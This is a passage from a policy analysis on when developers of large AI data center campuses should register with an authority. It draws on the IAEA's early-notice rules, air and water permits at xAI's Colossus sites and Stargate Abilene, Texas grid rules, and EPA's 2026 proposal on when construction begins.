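The legal consequences were less clear. Some months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the agency's Legal Adviser had considered a dispute over two other facilities and concluded that ignoring the modified code was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but hard to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's wording was broad, and the agency had accepted the old deadline for some 22 years. In November 2009, with 25 of its 35 members in favor, the Board nevertheless adopted a resolution urging Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility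 (Crail, *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*). In June 2024 the Board was still calling on Iran to apply the modified code (IAEA, 2025).

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Senator Warner's bill uses the same 180-day interval that the IAEA found too short. But the bill calls for figures on electricity and water, which take less preparation than an inspection. The comparison with the IAEA applies to an authority that wants to inspect or secure an AI site, and it depends on several premises.

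Moving the deadline gave the IAEA years more notice. Iran, for example, planned to start building its nuclear power plant at Darkhovin in 2011 and commission it in 2015. The gain would be smaller for data centers. At Abilene, a notice at the start of visible construction would have come 303 days earlier than a notice 180 days before the threshold crossing. At Colossus 2 it would have come 53 days earlier, and at Colossus 1 it would have come later. Any further gain from registering at the decision to build depends on how long the company plans before it builds, which may be only a few weeks for a fast-moving company.

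The IAEA also wants early designs because a plant's layout affects whether someone could remove material unnoticed. The Legal Adviser argued that checks during construction help ensure that no routes for doing so are built in. A data center's entrances, network connections and places for monitoring equipment matter in a partly similar way. But what a data center is used for depends much less on its layout, since a company can switch a hall to training without altering the building.

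A nuclear plant's purpose is clear when a state decides to build it, but a data center shell can hold ordinary cloud servers or AI chips, and the owner may choose the chips late. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects 1,481,000 H100e on 672 MW of IT power, based on Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is almost 80% more computing capacity per megawatt than the existing Stargate buildings next door have. The threshold for planned sites should therefore be set in megawatts, which the developer must know early, and the figure in OP/s should follow once the owner has chosen the hardware.

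The risk of secret construction is a weaker reason for early notice of AI campuses than of nuclear sites, at least for the largest campuses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* already covered 13 large US sites from public sources. A site appears in those sources only after someone has applied for a permit or started to build, but a gigawatt campus with thousands of construction workers is unlikely to stay hidden as long as Fordow did.

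Domestic regulators can enforce early notice more easily than the IAEA, which depends on states that can dispute its reading of an agreement for years. A national authority can fine a company or take it to court. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would apply the decision trigger to nuclear operators, requiring one that repurposes a facility to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation preliminary design information as soon as it decides to do so. A government can therefore ask a company for early notice, but the IAEA's experience supports this more strongly for slow projects than for a conversion like Colossus 1.

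### Plans change: the Abilene expansion

An early notice can quickly go out of date, as the land next to Stargate Abilene shows. Land clearing for two more buildings began there on November 2, 2025, when the expansion was meant for Oracle and OpenAI. By early March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the two companies had abandoned the expansion and that Meta was considering the space. Oracle called reports about the site false. According to Tom's Hardware, one of the Bloomberg reporters then clarified that the expansion lease was not going ahead, but that a separate agreement for 4.5 GW at other sites remained on track. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on the land.

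If the decision to build triggered registration, Crusoe would have had to register by November 2. The notice would presumably have named Oracle as the future chip owner and OpenAI as the user. Both entries would have been wrong 145 days later. The planned size had also changed, from a reported 600 MW to 900 MW, if the two figures measure the same thing. Epoch AI cites this case as evidence that plans can change even after construction begins.

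But the most useful parts of the notice would have stayed correct. Crusoe was still the developer, the site was the same and the project was still far above both thresholds. Epoch expects the first building to open on September 17, 2027, with about 738,000 H100e. A notice on the day land clearing began would have come 684 days before that. On the finished-cluster reading of the Commerce Department's schedule, the first notice would be due on April 15, 2027, 155 days before the opening. The tenant should be settled by then, but the authority would get the notice about 17 months later.

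The remedy is to require developers to correct the notice within perhaps 30 days of a change in size, tenant or schedule. Developers should also be able to enter "undecided" for the chip owner and user, so that they don't have to guess. A correction in early March could have saved the authority from having to rely on contradictory press reports. If no new tenant had turned up, negative reports like those in the Commerce proposal would have let the authority keep track of the cancelled project in case somebody revived it.

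A related objection is that companies can't report what they have not yet designed. Europe's nuclear regulators faced this objection in the 1990s, when a British minister warned that much of the design information they wanted might not exist nine months before construction started (Hansard 1993). The IAEA handles this by asking for preliminary information first. For the Darkhovin reactor, Iran supplied the type, capacity and schedule, and the agency then asked it to clarify the fuel design and layout. An AI register could likewise start with the location, developer, planned megawatts and expected opening date.

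### Secrecy and proof of intent

Developers have good reasons to keep an early project quiet. News of it can raise land prices, help competitors seeking the same grid capacity, or provoke local opposition before the developer has secured the site. A central list of future AI campuses would also interest foreign intelligence services. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the information it wanted was extremely sensitive and asked how to collect and store it, but it proposed to receive the first notifications by email.

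The proposal would have treated the filings as confidential. Paul, Weiss notes that the Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, would bar the government from publishing them unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. This confidentiality removes much of the commercial objection, but it conflicts with bills such as Representative Vindman's, which would publish information on proposed data centers. A rule could keep a notice confidential until the developer applies for its first public permit, when much of the information becomes public anyway. Hackers could still steal the notices before then, so the first filing should contain little more than the authority needs to plan its work.

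Proving intent is harder. At Darkhovin, the IAEA could point to public statements by Iranian officials that the government had decided to build. Company announcements are less reliable, as the Stargate venture shows, and companies that want to avoid a notice will not announce their plans. The Commerce proposal did not define what it means to "plan" a cluster. It did define "knowledge", a term borrowed from export controls, to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but its reporting duties never used the word. A future rule could use that definition to require a company to report once it knows that a site will probably exceed the threshold. Executives could then not avoid the duty by postponing the formal vote.

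The authority would still need evidence of the decision, and would mostly get it afterwards from contracts, purchase orders and internal schedules. Judging by Fordow, it would not always need to prove exactly when the company decided. If crews are clearing land for an unregistered site above the threshold, the notice is late whatever date the company gives for its decision. In the weeks or months before construction, the rule would depend largely on companies' honesty and their fear that the paperwork will later contradict them.

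## Registering when permits are sought or granted

A permit application is dated and held by someone other than the developer, so an authority doesn't have to work out when the company decided to build. It also comes fairly early, because the developer usually has to apply before it can build. But a large campus needs several permits from different offices, and the applications can be months apart. A rule that requires registration "at permitting" has to specify which permit counts and whether the duty begins at application or approval.

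### Five kinds of permit

| Permit or request | Usual applicant | What it shows about size | Public? | Better trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or site plan approval | Landowner or developer | Acreage, buildings, floor area | Usually | Application |
| Building permit | Developer or contractor | Floor area and cost, often for one building | Usually | Application |
| Air permit | Owner of the generators | Generator megawatts and emissions | Usually | Application or request for an exemption |
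| Water permits | Landowner, contractor or plant owner | Acres disturbed, volume of water | Usually | Application |
| Grid connection | Developer or an affiliate | Peak megawatts and start dates | Often not | Signed agreement |

Zoning approval can be the first approval a developer seeks, but it isn't needed where the land already has the right zoning. Effingham County, Georgia, held no zoning review for OpenAI's planned $20 billion campus because the project met existing standards. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026), commissioners approved a preliminary site plan in November, the second of three local reviews, and construction is due to begin in early 2027. The number of buildings is a poor guide to capacity, since OpenAI had changed the layout from four buildings to six without adding floor area.

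Floor area is not a much better guide to power use. The first two buildings at Stargate Abilene have about 480,000 square feet each, and Epoch AI estimates that each has 103 MW of IT power. An ordinary data center of the same size would need far less power because its racks draw about a tenth as much.

Air permits cover the generators, which on a grid-powered site are normally just the backup diesel engines. Not every data center needs an air permit. Virginia had over 660 data centers in November 2025, but the Congressional Research Service found only 184 air permits associated with them, plus 21 active applications.

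Water permits cover wastewater, cooling water and the rain that runs off a construction site. Builders generally need a stormwater permit to clear an acre or more, so this may be the permit that campuses on open land most often need. It records how much ground the builder will disturb but includes nothing about the computers.

A grid connection request comes closest to providing the information needed for a register, because it must state the load in megawatts. The utility or transmission company studies whether the grid can carry the load, but there is no standard federal process for these studies. The request is also often confidential.

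For most of these permits, the application is a better trigger for registration than the approval. The company controls when it applies, while the approval date depends on the agency and may not be final. Mississippi issued an air permit for xAI's turbines in March 2026, opponents appealed in April, and the state's permit board upheld it in November. If registration depended on approval, the company could argue for either March or November. Grid connections are the exception, because requesting one costs little and commits the developer to almost nothing.

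### What permits offer a register, and what they miss

The main advantage of tying registration to permits is that local officials could pass the documents on. If every permitting office had to send the authority a copy of each application for a project above a certain size, the authority could use those copies to identify developers that failed to register. Effingham County officials knew about the OpenAI campus for months before the public did in July 2026, but they kept it secret. A forwarding duty would therefore have to apply even where a county has agreed to keep a project quiet.

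The authority may not recognize the applicant's name. In Missouri, a company called NSI A1 is suing over Springfield's data center moratorium. KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) links it to the developer Trent Overhue, whose affiliated companies are involved in at least three other lawsuits in the region. xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, belong to MZX Tech LLC, a Wyoming company that xAI wholly owns, so a search of permit files for "xAI" could miss them. The registration form should therefore ask for the ultimate parent company and the intended user.

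A single project's permits can also be split between jurisdictions, as with the Southaven turbines. The turbines are in Mississippi, but the Colossus 2 data center is across the state line in Tennessee. Mississippi's regulator sees only the power plant, and officials in Memphis see only a large building. Neither file describes an AI data center, so the authority would need to link permits from different addresses.

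### Turbines and permits at Colossus

Permit dates at the two Colossus sites often came after the equipment was running. The table combines Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based on satellite images and public documents, with court and state records. The counts for Southaven up to December 2025 come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that cites emails between xAI's consultant and the state.

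| Date | Site | Turbines | Air permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2024 | Memphis | First mobile generators arrive | None |
| Jan 2025 | Memphis | Running | xAI applies for 15 turbines |
| Jul 2025 | Memphis | Running | County permits 15 turbines |
| Jul 29, 2025 | Southaven | None yet | State says portable turbines need no permit |
| Aug 1, 2025 | Southaven | 3 on site | None |
| Oct 31, 2025 | Southaven | 18 on site, at least 9 running | None |
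| Dec 18, 2025 | Southaven | 27 due on site, 495 MW | None |
| Mar 10, 2026 | Southaven | More arriving | State permits 41 other, permanent turbines |
| May 2026 | Southaven | 46 (state) or 59 (satellite count) | None for the temporary units |
| Jul 30, 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State sets dates for retiring them |

In Memphis, utilities had told xAI that grid power for its first cluster, Colossus 1, would take years, so the company brought in mobile generators. The cluster crossed 10^20 OP/s on September 2, 2024, about four months before xAI applied for an air permit and ten months before it received one. Under a rule tied to either the application or the permit, xAI would have registered a cluster that was already running. A rule tied to the first approach to a utility might have given earlier notice, because xAI must have asked about grid power before it chose the generators.

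The Memphis air permit also covered only part of the site's power supply. It allowed 15 turbines with a combined output of about 250 MW, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35. The site was also drawing 150 MW from the grid by May 2025 and had requested another 150 MW. An authority that knew only the air permit would have known about roughly half of the site's eventual supply. According to the unsigned wiki *Primary documents*, the county's air board dismissed opponents' appeal of the permit as moot in December 2025.

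The first useful document at Southaven was a request for a permit exemption. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to build "energy resources" with combustion turbines. Four days later, the department accepted that the turbines needed no permit as long as they stayed on trailers and ran for less than 12 months. Three turbines were on site by August 1.

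The July 25 email came 86 days before Colossus 2 crossed the lower threshold. A rule that counted only permit applications would not have counted that email. The state held a public hearing on the permanent turbines on February 17, 2026, and issued the permit on March 10, 142 days after the crossing. A register should therefore treat a request for an exemption as an application, since a company that asks whether it needs a permit is about as close to building as one that has applied.

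The Memphis utility had a document from even earlier. In May 2025, about five months before Colossus 2 crossed the threshold, the utility was studying options for supplying it with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, although xAI had not submitted a final request. A year later, the data center still had no utility power, so a rule triggered by a signed connection agreement would never have applied to it.

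The number of turbines then grew without any new application. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that xAI added units without notifying the state first, and that the department said the company didn't have to. But emails in the complaint show that the consultant announced nine units about a week before they were due. In May 2026, the state's count was still 13 below Cleanview's. An exemption can therefore leave a regulator knowing less about a site than a permit would, even when the equipment is the same.

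xAI isn't the only company to use equipment mounted on trailers. Holzman's *Consider the Lobstermen Affected by New York's Empire Wind* reports that the city of Eagan, Minnesota, has sued a data center company for running trailer-mounted chillers without local permits. If registration depended on permits for fixed equipment, developers would have another reason to use trailers.

### The turbine disputes at the end of 2026

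The legal dispute over Southaven is about whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source of pollution, like a truck, or a stationary one, like a factory. Federal rules count a turbine as stationary if it is not self-propelled while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. The NAACP also argues that Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for temporary equipment. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that large gas turbines like xAI's need permits.

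A federal judge agreed on October 30 that the turbines are not mobile sources and let the suit proceed (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop the turbines during the case. The Justice Department had also tried to end the suit on national security grounds, because the military uses xAI's models, but the judge rejected that attempt on October 19 (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). By November 30, the federal government was asking the court for permission to appeal (Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

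Mississippi's department says the ruling doesn't bind it because it is not a party to the case. Its July order gives xAI until July 14, 2027, to retire the 69 temporary turbines gradually, and allows 13 of them to run past the original 12-month limit. xAI asked for the extension because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the permit for the 41 permanent turbines survived a hearing on November 9 and 10. At the end of 2026, xAI therefore has a valid permit for the permanent plant, but the temporary turbines are running under an exemption that a federal judge found has no legal basis.

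xAI is in a separate dispute over water permits for its Southaven land, including the site of a planned $20 billion data center called MACROHARDRR. The company applied for construction stormwater permits in 2026, but state inspectors who visited on July 16 found that work had already begun, apparently around the start of the year at the data center site. The state intends to seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. xAI's parent company told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

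That sum is about 0.03% of the cost of the data center. A company in a hurry could accept such a fine to build faster, and if registration were tied only to permit applications, it would then register late or not at all. The register would need its own penalties and a rule that developers who build before applying for a permit must register when construction starts.

### Abilene: enough notice, but only part of the campus

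At Stargate Abilene, the permits came earlier relative to the threshold crossing, mainly because construction took longer. Crusoe's first air application covered two buildings. In January 2025, Crusoe applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for an on-site gas plant. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* puts the plant's initial capacity at 360 MW and its completion in January 2026.

| Site | Document | Date | Crossing of 10^20 OP/s | Crossing of 10^21 OP/s |
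|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Air application | Jan 2025 | 4 to 5 months earlier | Never |
| Colossus 2 | Utility study | May 2025 | About 5 months later | 10 to 11 months later |
| Colossus 2 | Exemption request | Jul 25, 2025 | 86 days later | 255 days later |
| Colossus 2 | Air permit issued | Mar 10, 2026 | 142 days earlier | 27 days later |
| Abilene | Gas plant application | Jan 2025 | 8 to 9 months later | About 16 months later |

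The January 2025 application would have given an authority the six months it needs to prepare inspections, even if Oracle had enough chips running by early August. But it would have come too late to influence the layout or protect the site during early construction, because Crusoe had started clearing the land seven to eight months earlier and had already finished the shell of the first building.

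Neither application showed the full size of the campus, which is at twice the higher threshold of 10^21 OP/s when finished. Two buildings come to only half of that threshold. The gas plant provides 360 MW, and the rest of the site's power comes from the grid. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, 10^21 OP/s needs about 409 MW of IT power, or 490 to 572 MW for the whole facility, so someone who took the plant as the site's entire power supply would conclude that Abilene was below the threshold.

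A permit application can therefore set the date of the notice, but the notice should report the planned capacity at full build-out, as with the decision trigger, rather than the capacity in the application. This should include power from other sources and buildings that will need later permits.

### Speculative and duplicate power requests

A rule based on grid connection requests would have the opposite problem, because developers would have to register many campuses that nobody will build. Connections can take years, so a developer that wants one campus may ask several utilities for the same amount of power and keep only the fastest offer. Each utility then counts the full load. Other developers request power for land they hope to sell to a technology company.

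At PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, only about 22% of the 60 GW of potential data center projects had reached advanced planning. The rest would equal almost 40 campuses the size of Abilene. PPL described the 60 GW as "interest", so it may include inquiries that never became formal requests. Some of the projects in advanced planning may not be built either. But if a register counted all 60 GW as planned capacity, most of the capacity it listed for this one utility would be speculative.

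The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for large customers that want to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. The threshold is 75 MW of total load at a single site, unless the commission finds that it needs a lower one. Because the total includes expansions, a developer can't avoid the standards by requesting 50 MW for each phase.

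A customer above the threshold must tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or a similar right, and make a financial commitment, such as security for each megawatt. The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, describes these requirements as a way to help ERCOT identify the load that is likely to become "real".

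The study fee probably deters few serious developers, because a 75 MW site costs nearly $3 billion at Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Site control and financial security are stronger deterrents, because a developer with five competing requests would have to tie up land and money for each. Their strength depends on the amounts the commission sets and on how much a developer gets back when it withdraws.

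The disclosure duty has gaps that matter for a national register. An earlier version of the bill from the Texas Legislature (2025) covered similar requests "inside or outside this state", but the final law covers only Texas, so a developer choosing between Texas and Oklahoma doesn't have to disclose a request in Oklahoma. The developer may also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details. The utility can pass the disclosure only to the commission and ERCOT, so an AI authority would probably have to get the information from the developer. A site like Colossus 2, which generates all its own power, may never file a request.

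The Texas law's 75 MW threshold is also slightly too high to cover every site above the lower reference threshold of 10^20 OP/s. With Abilene's hardware, a facility drawing 49 to 57 MW can reach that level, so a 60 MW site could exceed it without falling under the law.

### Keeping false entries out of the register

With the decision trigger, a few unnecessary notices do less harm than a missing one. That argument is weaker when most entries may be false. An authority that prepared inspections for every power request would waste most of its effort, and officials who used the register to estimate national computing capacity would get a figure several times too high.

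Recording requests as provisional entries and leaving them out of the capacity total would solve this. It would be better than ignoring requests until the developer signs an agreement, which would also work but would discard the earliest document found for Colossus 2. A provisional entry would become firm once the developer controls the site and has either posted security for the power or applied for a permit to build or generate. Provisional entries would expire unless the developer renewed them, perhaps every six months.

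Developers should also have to link alternative sites for the same project, as Texas requires within its borders. If a company requests 1 GW in each of three states but plans to build at only one site, the register would then show one project with three possible locations and count 1 GW instead of 3 GW. This only works if the authority knows that the three applicants belong to the same company, which is another reason to require applicants to name their parent company.

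## Registering before construction: the air-permit model

The air permits at Colossus and Abilene fall under New Source Review (NSR), a federal program Congress created in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977. NSR requires a company to get a permit before it starts building a large source of air pollution. Regulators and companies have argued ever since about which work counts as the start of construction. Their answers are useful for a registration rule tied to construction, but some of the reasoning behind them is specific to licensing and doesn't carry over to a company that only has to file a notice.

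### Two definitions of starting

The full program applies to major sources. In areas that meet national air quality standards, a plant of an industrial type listed in the Act is major if it could emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant, and any other plant is major if it could emit 250 tons, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). A company can stay below the threshold by accepting a limit on its emissions. Many "minor" sources are large facilities, including data centers, that accepted such limits to get an easier permit, according to an environmental lawyer interviewed in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026). A register that relied on major-source permits would miss these facilities.

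The rules use two similar terms for the start of a project. One is "begin actual construction", which a company may not do without a permit. The definition dates from 1980 and covers permanent physical work on an "emissions unit", which is any part of a plant that emits or could emit a pollutant. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Begin Actual Construction*, a state rule with nearly the same wording, lists examples such as supports for buildings, foundations, underground pipework and permanent storage structures.

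"Commence" has a different definition. A company has commenced construction when it holds all the permits it needs before building and has either started a continuous program of work on site or signed binding agreements for that work that it can't cancel or change "without substantial loss". In both cases, it must plan to finish the work within a reasonable time.

Congress needed this second term, "commence construction," to decide which projects were far enough along in 1977 not to need the new permit. The term also sets a deadline, because a company that receives a permit normally has 18 months to commence construction. EPA's *Commence Construction*, an index of guidance letters, lists several letters on when the agency will extend that deadline.

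A made-up gas plant for a data center shows how the terms differ:

| Date | Event | Begun actual construction? | Commenced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 10 | Developer signs a $200 million building contract with a $50 million cancellation charge | No | No, it has no permit |
| Mar 1 | Crews clear and level the land | No | No |
| Jun 1 | Developer receives its last permit | No | Yes, through the contract |
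| Jul 1 | Crews pour the turbine foundations | Yes | Yes |

The developer commences in June even though it has done no permanent work on the site. If its crews had poured the foundations on May 1, it would have begun actual construction illegally and still would not have commenced.

The wording about substantial loss would also help a rule based on the decision to build, because such a rule has to separate real commitments from tentative ones. Under that wording, a chip order with a large cancellation charge would count as a real commitment, but the $100,000 study fee for a grid connection in Texas would not.

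### Why the permit comes first

The Clean Air Act doesn't define when construction begins, so the EPA had to. In an October 1978 memo, the agency considered a company that wanted to put up a building before it had a permit for the equipment inside. The agency thought it would be very hard to refuse the permit if doing so would turn a finished part of the project into an idle "white elephant", so it preferred to stop the work early.

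A second memo in December 1978 prohibited permanent work before a permit was issued. At their own risk, companies could plan, order equipment, clear and grade land, and store materials on site, but they could not pour foundations or lay underground pipes. The EPA applied this rule strictly. In 1993 it treated a retaining wall and excavation at a Georgia Pacific site as prohibited work, and in 1995 it told Minnesota that companies in cold states could not pour footings before winter while they waited for a permit. In 1996 it said its concern was that companies would put "equity in the ground" to weaken the regulator's discretion.

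The sunk-cost argument combines two effects. One is that changes become more expensive as a building takes shape. Congress heard testimony in the 1970s that a system for removing sulfur from a plant's exhaust cost 25% less if it was built with the plant than if it was added later. Suppose such a system costs $6 million during construction and $8 million afterward, and a regulator values the cleaner air at $7 million. The regulator would require the system before construction but not after it, even if it ignored what the company had already spent.

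The other effect is that officials are reluctant to waste money already spent. Refusing a permit before construction costs the company its expected profit, while refusing one for a finished plant leaves a useless building, unpaid lenders and workers without jobs. Officials may therefore approve a plant that they would have rejected before it was built.

Mississippi's treatment of xAI's temporary turbines could be a recent example of the sunk-cost effect. The data center already depended on the turbines when the state chose to retire them gradually rather than shut them down at once. But the state also maintained that the turbines were legal, which would explain the decision on its own.

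The argument is weaker for registration. An authority that can't refuse a project has no decision that a company could influence by building early. The rising cost of changes still matters if the authority wants to ask for a different layout, and both effects would matter if registration were the first step toward a license. But if a company only has to provide information, neither effect is a reason to make it wait for an answer.

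### The EPA's proposal of May 2026

The EPA now wants to change what can be built before an air permit is issued, and its current position has been unsettled for some time. A 1986 memo extended the ban on construction before permitting to "any installations necessary to accommodate" an emissions unit, and to the entire project if it couldn't serve its purpose without that unit. On that reading, a campus that depended on its own gas turbines arguably could not start building its data halls either. EPA (2020), a draft memo, described the practice as treating almost any permanent physical work on site as the start of construction. The draft would have limited the ban to the emissions unit itself, but the agency never finalized it.

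In September 2025 the EPA took a similar position in a letter about a chip factory that the Taiwanese company TSMC was building in Arizona. TSMC wanted to put up the core and shell of a building before it had its permit, without installing any manufacturing equipment, pollution controls or foundations for emitting equipment. The EPA concluded that the county could allow this under its own rules. The law firm Jackson Walker told its clients in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* that this reading could shorten data center schedules by months.

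The proposal, published on May 13, 2026, would write a similar approach into the federal regulations. A company would begin actual construction only when it started physical work on "pollutant-emitting activities", meaning equipment or components that emit or could emit a regulated pollutant. Before it had a permit, it could do the following work:

- clear, grade and excavate land, including blasting and some pile driving, and pave surfaces;
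- build offices and some storage buildings;
- build concrete pads, foundations, walls and roofs, as long as the structure is not closed in on the interior side and has no features made specifically for emitting equipment;
- install the wiring, pipes and supports that bring electricity, water and telecommunications to the site or its buildings.

For an AI campus, this would probably cover most of the visible construction. Computer racks don't emit air pollutants, so the rule probably wouldn't stop a developer from installing them. The turbines and backup generators would still have to wait for the permit, along with any foundations, ducts or anchor bolts designed specifically for them. The phrase about the interior side is less clear, and a developer might have to leave a building partly open until the permit was issued. State and local agencies would decide doubtful cases.

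The EPA's main argument is legal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a law just because the law is ambiguous. The EPA now believes that, under the best reading of the Clean Air Act, the permit requirement applies to things that emit pollution and not to other work, however permanent or expensive. It also found no sign in the Act that Congress was worried about "equity in the ground", the money a developer has already put into a site before getting a permit.

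The practical argument for EPA's proposal is that waiting for a permit delays construction. NSR permits often take a year or more, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026), and a company in a cold region can lose a building season while it waits. In its press release for the proposal, EPA (2026) also presented the change as support for AI infrastructure and power generation.

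The EPA no longer considers the sunk-cost argument a good reason for the ban. It points out that permitting authorities have almost 50 years of experience, and it would expect them to ignore both the money an applicant has already spent and the added cost of altering finished structures. In the sulfur example, the regulator would count $6 million even though the company now had to pay $8 million, and would still require the system. This would solve the problem if officials could do it consistently. But the proposed text does not yet explicitly bar them from considering an applicant's losses, and the EPA is asking whether it should.

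The Natural Resources Defense Council and ten other organizations argue in *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) that the proposal is illegal because the Act requires a permit to construct a "major emitting facility", which they read as an entire plant. They cite a passage where Congress wrote "sources or emissions units", which would make little sense if the two were the same. The Act also requires some permit decisions to compare alternative sites, sizes and production processes, and the groups argue that this comparison means little once the company has started building at its preferred site.

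This last objection seems the hardest to answer. An official can leave a $2 million alteration out of a calculation, but can't change the fact that a finished shell makes one site faster to complete than any other. The NRDC Action Fund's campaign letter, *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, argues more broadly that pressure to approve becomes overwhelming once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but it gives no cases to show how often this happens. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) quotes a similar Sierra Club complaint about companies breaking ground before their permits are secure.

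The EPA planned to finish the rule by September 2026. In October, National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) still described it as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it by early December. A final rule would apply directly where the EPA or a state uses the current federal text. Other states with their own approved programs might have up to three years to revise them and could keep stricter rules.

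If the proposal becomes final, air permits will be less useful for finding AI campuses early, because developers will be able to start building data halls before they apply. A registration rule would therefore need its own definition of construction.

### Where to draw the line on a computing campus

The EPA's proposal separates the question of what a company needs a permit to build from the question of when construction starts. For an AI register, computing equipment is the equivalent of equipment that emits pollution. If a rule copied the 2026 approach literally, a company could build the whole campus without giving notice and register when it installed the first rack. Under the 1980 approach, it would have to register before pouring the foundations.

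The table shows how many days before the threshold crossing (10^20 OP/s) each kind of work took place at the three sites. Where the date comes from a satellite image, the work may have been finished earlier.

| Possible line | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visible work | 131 | 233 | 483 |
| Foundations and shell | Already there | Partly there | Shell finished about 8 months before or earlier |
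| Substation | No date | No date | First one built in 2022 |
| Cooling plant | No date | At least 41 | At least 90 |
| First racks | At least 22 | No date | About 3 months |

The rack line gives too little warning. Even at Abilene, the three months shrink to about six weeks if Oracle had enough chips running by early August. Cooling is a better sign of the intended use, because a large set of chillers next to a building means the developer expects a lot of heat. But the chillers are installed too late to give the authority six months to prepare inspections. Their installation would also be hard to date, since a developer installs dozens of them over weeks or months.

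A substation can be built at almost any time. Abilene's first substation was there two years before Crusoe cleared the land, and Colossus 2 has been running on its own turbines. Foundations and shells are easier to date, but they would not have triggered registration at Colossus 1, because xAI moved into an old factory.

The remaining possible trigger is the first work on the site. A registration rule can use that work to set the date and planned capacity, as with the earlier triggers, to decide whether a project must register. The EPA has always allowed companies to clear land without a permit, and now explains that cleared land may become something that never pollutes. A cleared field can likewise become a warehouse instead of a data center, but a rule based on planned capacity doesn't have to infer a site's purpose from the state of the ground.

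For a converted building, the rule needs an equivalent of land clearing, or the developer could argue that it never began construction. The equivalent could be the first physical work to prepare the building for the planned load, such as stripping out old equipment, cutting openings for pipes or laying power cables. Soil tests and surveys should not count, because developers often do them to decide whether they want the site.

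### The analogy as an argument

NSR supports early registration of AI campuses only if the two kinds of project are alike in the ways that matter. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Important choices about a facility become fixed during construction.
2. An authority that receives early notice can change those choices.
3. Construction takes long enough for the notice to be useful.
4. Construction work shows what the facility is for.
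5. Companies should therefore notify the authority before construction begins.

All four premises are fairly safe for something like an oil refinery. It takes years to build, its process equipment is recognizable, and the permit writer can insist on better pollution controls while they are still cheap. The premises fit Colossus 1 (a retrofitted factory) and Abilene (a cleared site) less well.

At Abilene, construction fixed the positions of the buildings, entrances, cooling pipes and network cable routes. Crusoe put up the first shell within about eight months of clearing the land. The other buildings followed over nearly two years, so an authority that learned something from the first could still have asked for changes to the later ones. At Colossus 1, the location and walls were fixed long before xAI arrived, but xAI still had to choose where to put the power equipment, cooling and network,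 which matter more to an inspector than the outer walls.

The most important choice at either site is whether the chips train new models or serve customers, and construction doesn't settle it. The premise therefore holds for physical security and inspectors' access, but largely fails for decisions about training.

An air permit works because the agency can refuse it or attach conditions. A registration authority can only ask a developer to change its design, unless it holds some other power over the project. Crusoe might have agreed to add a spare cable duct and an empty room for monitoring equipment at Abilene, because these cost little to include at the design stage. It would have been less likely to agree to move a building or add a second fence around every hall. xAI would not wait for grid power at Colossus 1, so it probably would have refused any request that delayed the opening.

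An authority that only wants to inspect the site doesn't need this premise. The notice gives it time to change its own plans, by hiring engineers or getting staff cleared, and the developer can still build what it intended.

Preparing inspections takes six months. A notice on the first day of visible work would have left almost ten months more than that at the cleared site, but less than six months at the factory.

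A rule could make up the difference by requiring notice before work starts. At Colossus 1, a notice 60 days in advance would have been due on February 24, 2024, 191 days before the crossing. That would have left enough time for inspections, with only about a week to spare.

The premise that a site's purpose is visible is the weakest one at both Abilene and Colossus 1. At Abilene, the first stages would have looked much the same for a warehouse or an ordinary data center, and the equipment that suggests AI, such as dense cooling, comes near the end. At Colossus 1, an observer would have seen a new road to an old factory, and then generators, which many industrial sites use.

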